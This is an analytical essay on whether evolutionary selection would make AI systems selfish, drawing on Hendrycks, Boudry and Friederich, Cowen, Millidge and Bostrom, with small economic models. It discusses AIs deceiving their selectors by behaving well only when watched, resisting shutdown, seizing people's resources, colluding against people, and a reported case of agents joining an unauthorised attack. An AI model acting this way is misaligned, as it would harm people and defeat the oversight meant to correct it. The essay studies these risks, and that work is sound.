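Natural selection by definition requires heritable traits that affect fitness, so Metzger can't dismiss those either. If an AI designs its descendants, new traits come from a different source, but successful traits still have to pass from one generation to the next.

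Yudkowsky added that intelligence improves designs much faster than selection does. Metzger agreed that intelligence would guide much of the change, but expected competition for limited resources to influence it too. In the Price equation, redesign falls under the term for changes made in copying, and competition falls under the covariance term. If Yudkowsky was right that redesign would dominate, the character of future AIs would depend mainly on their designers, who might themselves be AIs.

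### Wild selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will probably make the most influential AIs selfish. He starts from the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and differential fitness. AI systems vary because different users want different things. New systems resemble old ones because developers copy, adapt or imitate them, and even a system trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some systems spread more than others. AIs might go through many generations in minutes, so selection could change them far faster than it changes people.

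Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, intentionally or not, often at the expense of others. He also applies the word to AIs that help each other but not humans. He can therefore accept that selection makes AIs cooperate with each other and still deny that it makes them friendly to people.

He expects several harmful traits to spread. An AI that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Owners hesitate to switch off an AI their business depends on. An AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. This last argument is a version of Hume's argument about the sensible knave, and it fails if customers can recognise such an AI and avoid it.

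Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it acts on AIs, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody does the choosing. Dog breeding also meets the broad definition, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

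Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats qualify only partly, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems have qualified so far, because developers decide which ones to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. AI development also differs from evolution in the wild because companies borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent, and engineers make large changes on purpose.

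Domestication does not guarantee safety. An army could select AIs for their ability to kill, much as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. Selection also works only on traits that breeders can observe. Darwin, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that man can act only on "external and visible characters". A dog shows its aggression by biting, but an AI that understands how people select it could behave well whenever they might catch it misbehaving. Molloy's plan to breed friendly AIs had the same problem.

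Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already have to be selfish to deceive its breeders like this, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but the first selfish AI could arise by accident in training, as mutants do in nature, and deception could then protect it from selection. They also doubt that selfishness could grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Human history gives some reason to think it could at least persist, since societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating either. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that people with predatory tendencies usually hide them when they might face punishment.

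### Selection by customers

Hendrycks put the probability of a catastrophe above 80%, but he offered no formal model of how selection would cause one. The economist Tyler Cowen asked for such a model in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*. He wanted it to include the simple ideas that people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, and that people can make contracts that reward AIs for good work.

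The first idea is easy to model. Suppose that a ruthless AI earns its user 1 more per task than a careful one but does harm worth 10. Users copy whichever AI seems better for them, so they count only the harm that falls on them and that they trace to the AI. If *u* is the share of the harm that falls on the user and *d* is the chance that the user traces it, the ruthless AI spreads when

10*ud* < 1.

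| Share of the harm that falls on the user | Chance that the user traces it | Harm that the user counts | AI that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 | Careful |
| 100% | 5% | 0.5 | Ruthless |
| 5% | 100% | 0.5 | Ruthless |
| 50%, after paying compensation | 50% | 2.5 | Careful |

Cowen doubts that people want ruthless assistants, and the first row supports him. He also asks whether the danger would come from AIs in finance. A trading program might well belong in the third row, because its user keeps the profits while others bear most of the harm. Customers can therefore spread a harmful AI even if they see exactly what it does. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and others, 2025) lists selection pressures as one of seven factors that can make systems of many AIs dangerous.

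The model also helps explain the industries with which Boudry and Friederich compare AI. Competition has made flying safer because passengers bear the harm and can't overlook a crash. Security failures that came to light after the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of the airline Pan Am. Nuclear power has also become much safer, contrary to early predictions that competition would erode its standards. But a reactor accident can harm people who never bought its electricity, so customers' choices alone would not have made nuclear power safe enough, and its safety depended more on regulation.

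Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than either industry, because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. They add that farmers bred crops and animals for centuries without understanding heredity, although their experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned out poisonous. Farmers soon find out if a potato is poisonous, but if an AI causes harm slowly or in secret, *d* is low, and selection may favour it however carefully people choose.

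Contracts, Cowen's other idea, could give an AI a reason to serve its user. In economic theory, an agent that doesn't mind risk works as well as its employer could wish if it bears all the gains and losses from its work. A risk-averse agent works less than is ideal but may still do a fair amount, and people would stop investing in AIs that did nothing. Such a contract requires that the AI wants the reward and can't simply take what its user owns, and that someone enforces the terms.

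Neither idea protects people once humans no longer decide which AIs to copy. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about the danger if AIs "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing time. They add that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution rather than leave it to blind selection. Such planning could spare the AIs a wasteful struggle, but it would not give people any say.

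### What AIs could gain from people

Reciprocity would protect people only if AIs got something in return. Leitl argued in 2000 that a superintelligence gains nothing from dealing with humans. Hendrycks makes the milder claim that reciprocity makes sense while AIs are about as capable as people, but not once they are far more capable, noting that people rarely cooperate with ravens.

By the principle of comparative advantage, a gap in ability does not by itself remove the gains from trade. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 1,000 calculations or 100 repairs, while a person can do 1 calculation or 2 repairs. In the time the AI takes to make one repair, it could do 10 calculations. If it instead does 5 calculations for the person in exchange for each repair, it saves enough time for 5 more, and the person gets 10 calculations for an hour's work rather than 1.

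But trade does not protect what the person owns. In this example, the AI gains 10 calculations an hour from trading. If the energy and materials that keep the person alive could run a second AI, seizing them would yield up to 1,000. The first AI then has a reason to trade only if something prevents it from taking them, such as the law, other AIs or the person's own power to resist. Leitl's claim is too strong, since a superintelligence might gain something by trading with people, but it might gain much more by taking what they own.

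Reputation could protect people who have no power to resist if AIs refused to deal with any AI that cheated a person. Hendrycks gives this possibility little attention. Boyd and Richerson's result on punishment suggests that a population of AIs could enforce such a custom even if it benefited none of them. But their result applies equally to a custom of ignoring people, which would take AIs less effort to follow. A population that already protects people might continue to, but neither reputation nor punishment explains why selection would lead AIs to start.

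Berglas argued in 2014 that software that can copy itself has little need of partners. A person who needs help has to persuade someone else to give it, whereas an AI can run a second copy of itself. This argument counts against cooperation between different AIs as well as cooperation with people. It is less convincing for AIs that control different resources, since an AI cannot get a rival's resources by copying itself. But people would mostly have labour to offer, which an AI could replace with copies of itself.

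### Kinship, groups and moral reasoning

Hendrycks expects kin selection to make AIs favour each other over people. He states Hamilton's rule backwards, saying that the ratio of cost to benefit must exceed relatedness (*r*), but his conclusion still holds when the rule is corrected. He also says that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them as people treat cows. But *r* doesn't measure overall similarity. A person doesn't carry an AI's code, so *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough to satisfy the rule. The person might reward a helpful AI by making more copies of it, but that is again selection by customers rather than kin selection.

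Selection between groups could favour AIs that cooperate with people if groups that include people outcompete groups of AIs alone. This requires people to contribute more to a group than it uses to support them. They clearly do now, since AIs rely on people to build and maintain their hardware. Hendrycks expects this to end when AIs surpass people at every task, and AIs would then do better in groups without people.

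He adds that group selection makes groups vicious towards each other, citing chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops. Selection may instead make agents merely stingy towards outsiders, as in Efferson and colleagues' simulations. People could survive stingy AIs as long as they kept their own land and energy, but might not if the AIs also used up those resources without regard for people.

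AIs without Friendliness can also work together against people's wishes, even without a long history of competition between groups. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported an example in August 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents joined in an unauthorised attack.

Moral reasoning might extend AIs' concern to people even if selection does not, as Waser hoped. Hendrycks replies that this would require reason to be able to discover moral truths, those truths to be good for humans, and AIs to act on them. An AI might conclude, for example, that it should maximise total pleasure, and replace people with digital minds that produce more of it. Moral reasoning might still lead AIs to care about people, but his argument shows that intelligence alone does not guarantee this.

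### Millidge's conditions, applied to people

Millidge named six conditions under which competition produces cooperative values. The last column of the table applies them to dealings between AIs and people.

| Condition | Why it matters | Between AIs and people |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain individuals, and nobody can dictate terms to everyone else | Fails if AIs become far more powerful |
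| Positive-sum dealings | Agents with completely opposed goals gain nothing by cooperating | Holds, but AIs may gain more by taking than by trading |
| Control of defection and deception | Defectors would otherwise exploit cooperators | One-sided if AIs can detect people's deception but not the reverse |
| Memory and reputation | In a single encounter, defecting always pays more | Helps only if AIs hold the mistreatment of people against each other |
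| Communication | Large-scale cooperation depends on it | People have only slow, imprecise language |
| Limited computation | Agents that can work out every case don't need values | Weakens as AIs gain computing power |

Several of these conditions may hold better among AIs than among people. Millidge suggests that AIs could send each other their internal states directly instead of putting thoughts into words. They could keep a record of every defection, even one from 60 years ago that people might forget. They might also expect to deal with each other indefinitely, so there would be no last round in which to defect. They could monitor each other's thoughts or merge. If they are wiser than people, they may avoid wars that leave everyone worse off.

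Millidge also sees obstacles to cooperation. An AI that cares only about paper clips and one that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two people who each want many things at different times. The gap in power between AIs may also grow. He points out, however, that an AI stronger than any other agent may be weaker than all of them together. A coalition can still restrain the strongest AI, but people would benefit only if the coalition had some reason to protect them.

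Millidge thinks that if cooperation among AIs became easy enough, they could form "super-minds", as single cells once formed animals. The difficulty of controlling generals and officials, who may rebel or keep the taxes, limits the size of human empires. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Some members of a super-mind might still start reproducing for themselves, which he compares to cancer. He also suggests members might join only for particular tasks and then separate, as the cells of slime moulds do.

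Millidge expects a super-mind to need values that many minds can share, since nobody who dislikes its goals would choose to join. One commenter on the talk objected that a merger could weight each side's goals by its bargaining power. A mind with 1% of the bargaining power would then get 1% of the weight, and could still gain from joining. Under the same rule, people's goals would get very little weight if people had little to offer and little power to resist.

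Other commenters accepted that AIs might develop something like trust, affection and coalitions, but saw no reason to expect these to include humans. One compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and make agreements, but said that a world with only corporations in it would be dead. Another pointed out that human cooperation arose among people of similar power, while other species have fared badly under human dominance. Millidge himself appears to have replied, conceding that the cooperation "doesn't have to involve humans".

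Millidge suggests that people who want to be included could connect their brains directly to AIs, so that they could communicate as fast as AIs do. He also suggests aligning as many AIs as possible with human values, even if the alignment is imperfect and varies between AIs. The well-aligned majority would then have reason to join forces against any AI that threatened what they valued. Hendrycks proposes a similar coalition that includes people, which he calls an AI Leviathan. He warns that it would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and that it would be catastrophic if its members turned on people together. Either coalition would protect humans only if its AIs already cared about humans, or depended on them, when it formed.

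### Changing what is fit

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asked what would happen to "eudaemonic agents", beings that value friendship, art and play for their own sake, if others gave these up to work and reproduce. Eudaemonic agents might be biological people, computer emulations of people or conscious AIs. They could die out, or they could keep their numbers while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. He counted both outcomes as disasters, because even if eudaemonic agents survived, their competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

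Bostrom did not think that eudaemonic agents, the less efficient kind, would necessarily lose a war over resources. Unlike plants and most animals, both kinds of agent can form alliances, and each alliance could include both kinds. If advanced minds can prove that they are permanently committed to an alliance, rival alliances might bargain for members at the start of the war. Eudaemonic agents that joined the winning side would then be safe for good. Applied to people and AIs, this argument gives people some hope as long as they have something to offer while the outcome is still open, since a side that is sure to win no longer needs to bargain.

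A war would still be wasteful and dangerous, so Bostrom looked for ways to prevent the problem. People could try to stop single-minded reproducers from arising. AIs and emulations could avoid copying errors by checking every copy, but growth, learning and new combinations of abilities can also change what an agent wants. Some people alive today would also probably make as many copies of themselves as they could. Bostrom therefore preferred to change which traits selection favours, for instance by taxing traits that threaten eudaemonic agents and subsidising those agents with the proceeds.

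A simple model gives the size of the tax needed. Suppose that the wealth of single-minded agents grows by 10% a year and that of eudaemonic agents by 6%, and that a yearly tax on the first group's wealth pays for a subsidy to the second. If eudaemonic agents own a share *x* of all wealth, a tax of 4*x* percentage points makes both groups' wealth grow at the same rate, 10 − 4*x* per cent a year. The last column compares this society with a rival that starts with the same wealth, levies no such tax and grows by 10% a year.

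| Share of wealth that eudaemonic agents keep | Tax, in percentage points | Growth of the society | Size of the rival after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 8% | 6.3 times as large |
| 10% | 0.4 | 9.6% | 44% larger |
| 1% | 0.04 | 9.96% | 4% larger |

Eudaemonic agents aren't outcompeted within a society that protects them, but selection between societies favours societies that don't. Cooperators face the same conflict between levels, except that with eudaemonic agents, the policy that protects the slower type also slows the group. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run, because it would have no rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance of powers, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces.

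The table suggests his conclusion depends on how much of the world's wealth people want to keep. A society that reserved 1% for its slower members would lose so little that luck or better government could easily make up for it over a century. But AIs may grow much faster than 10% a year. Bostrom thought a population of emulations could double within days, and at that rate a small disadvantage could become decisive in far less than a century. The model also assumes the larger rival leaves the smaller society alone.

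Bostrom warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he left open whether anyone should work towards one now. If AIs ran a singleton, people's survival would depend on whether those AIs wanted it, since there would be no competitors to force the singleton to treat people well or badly.
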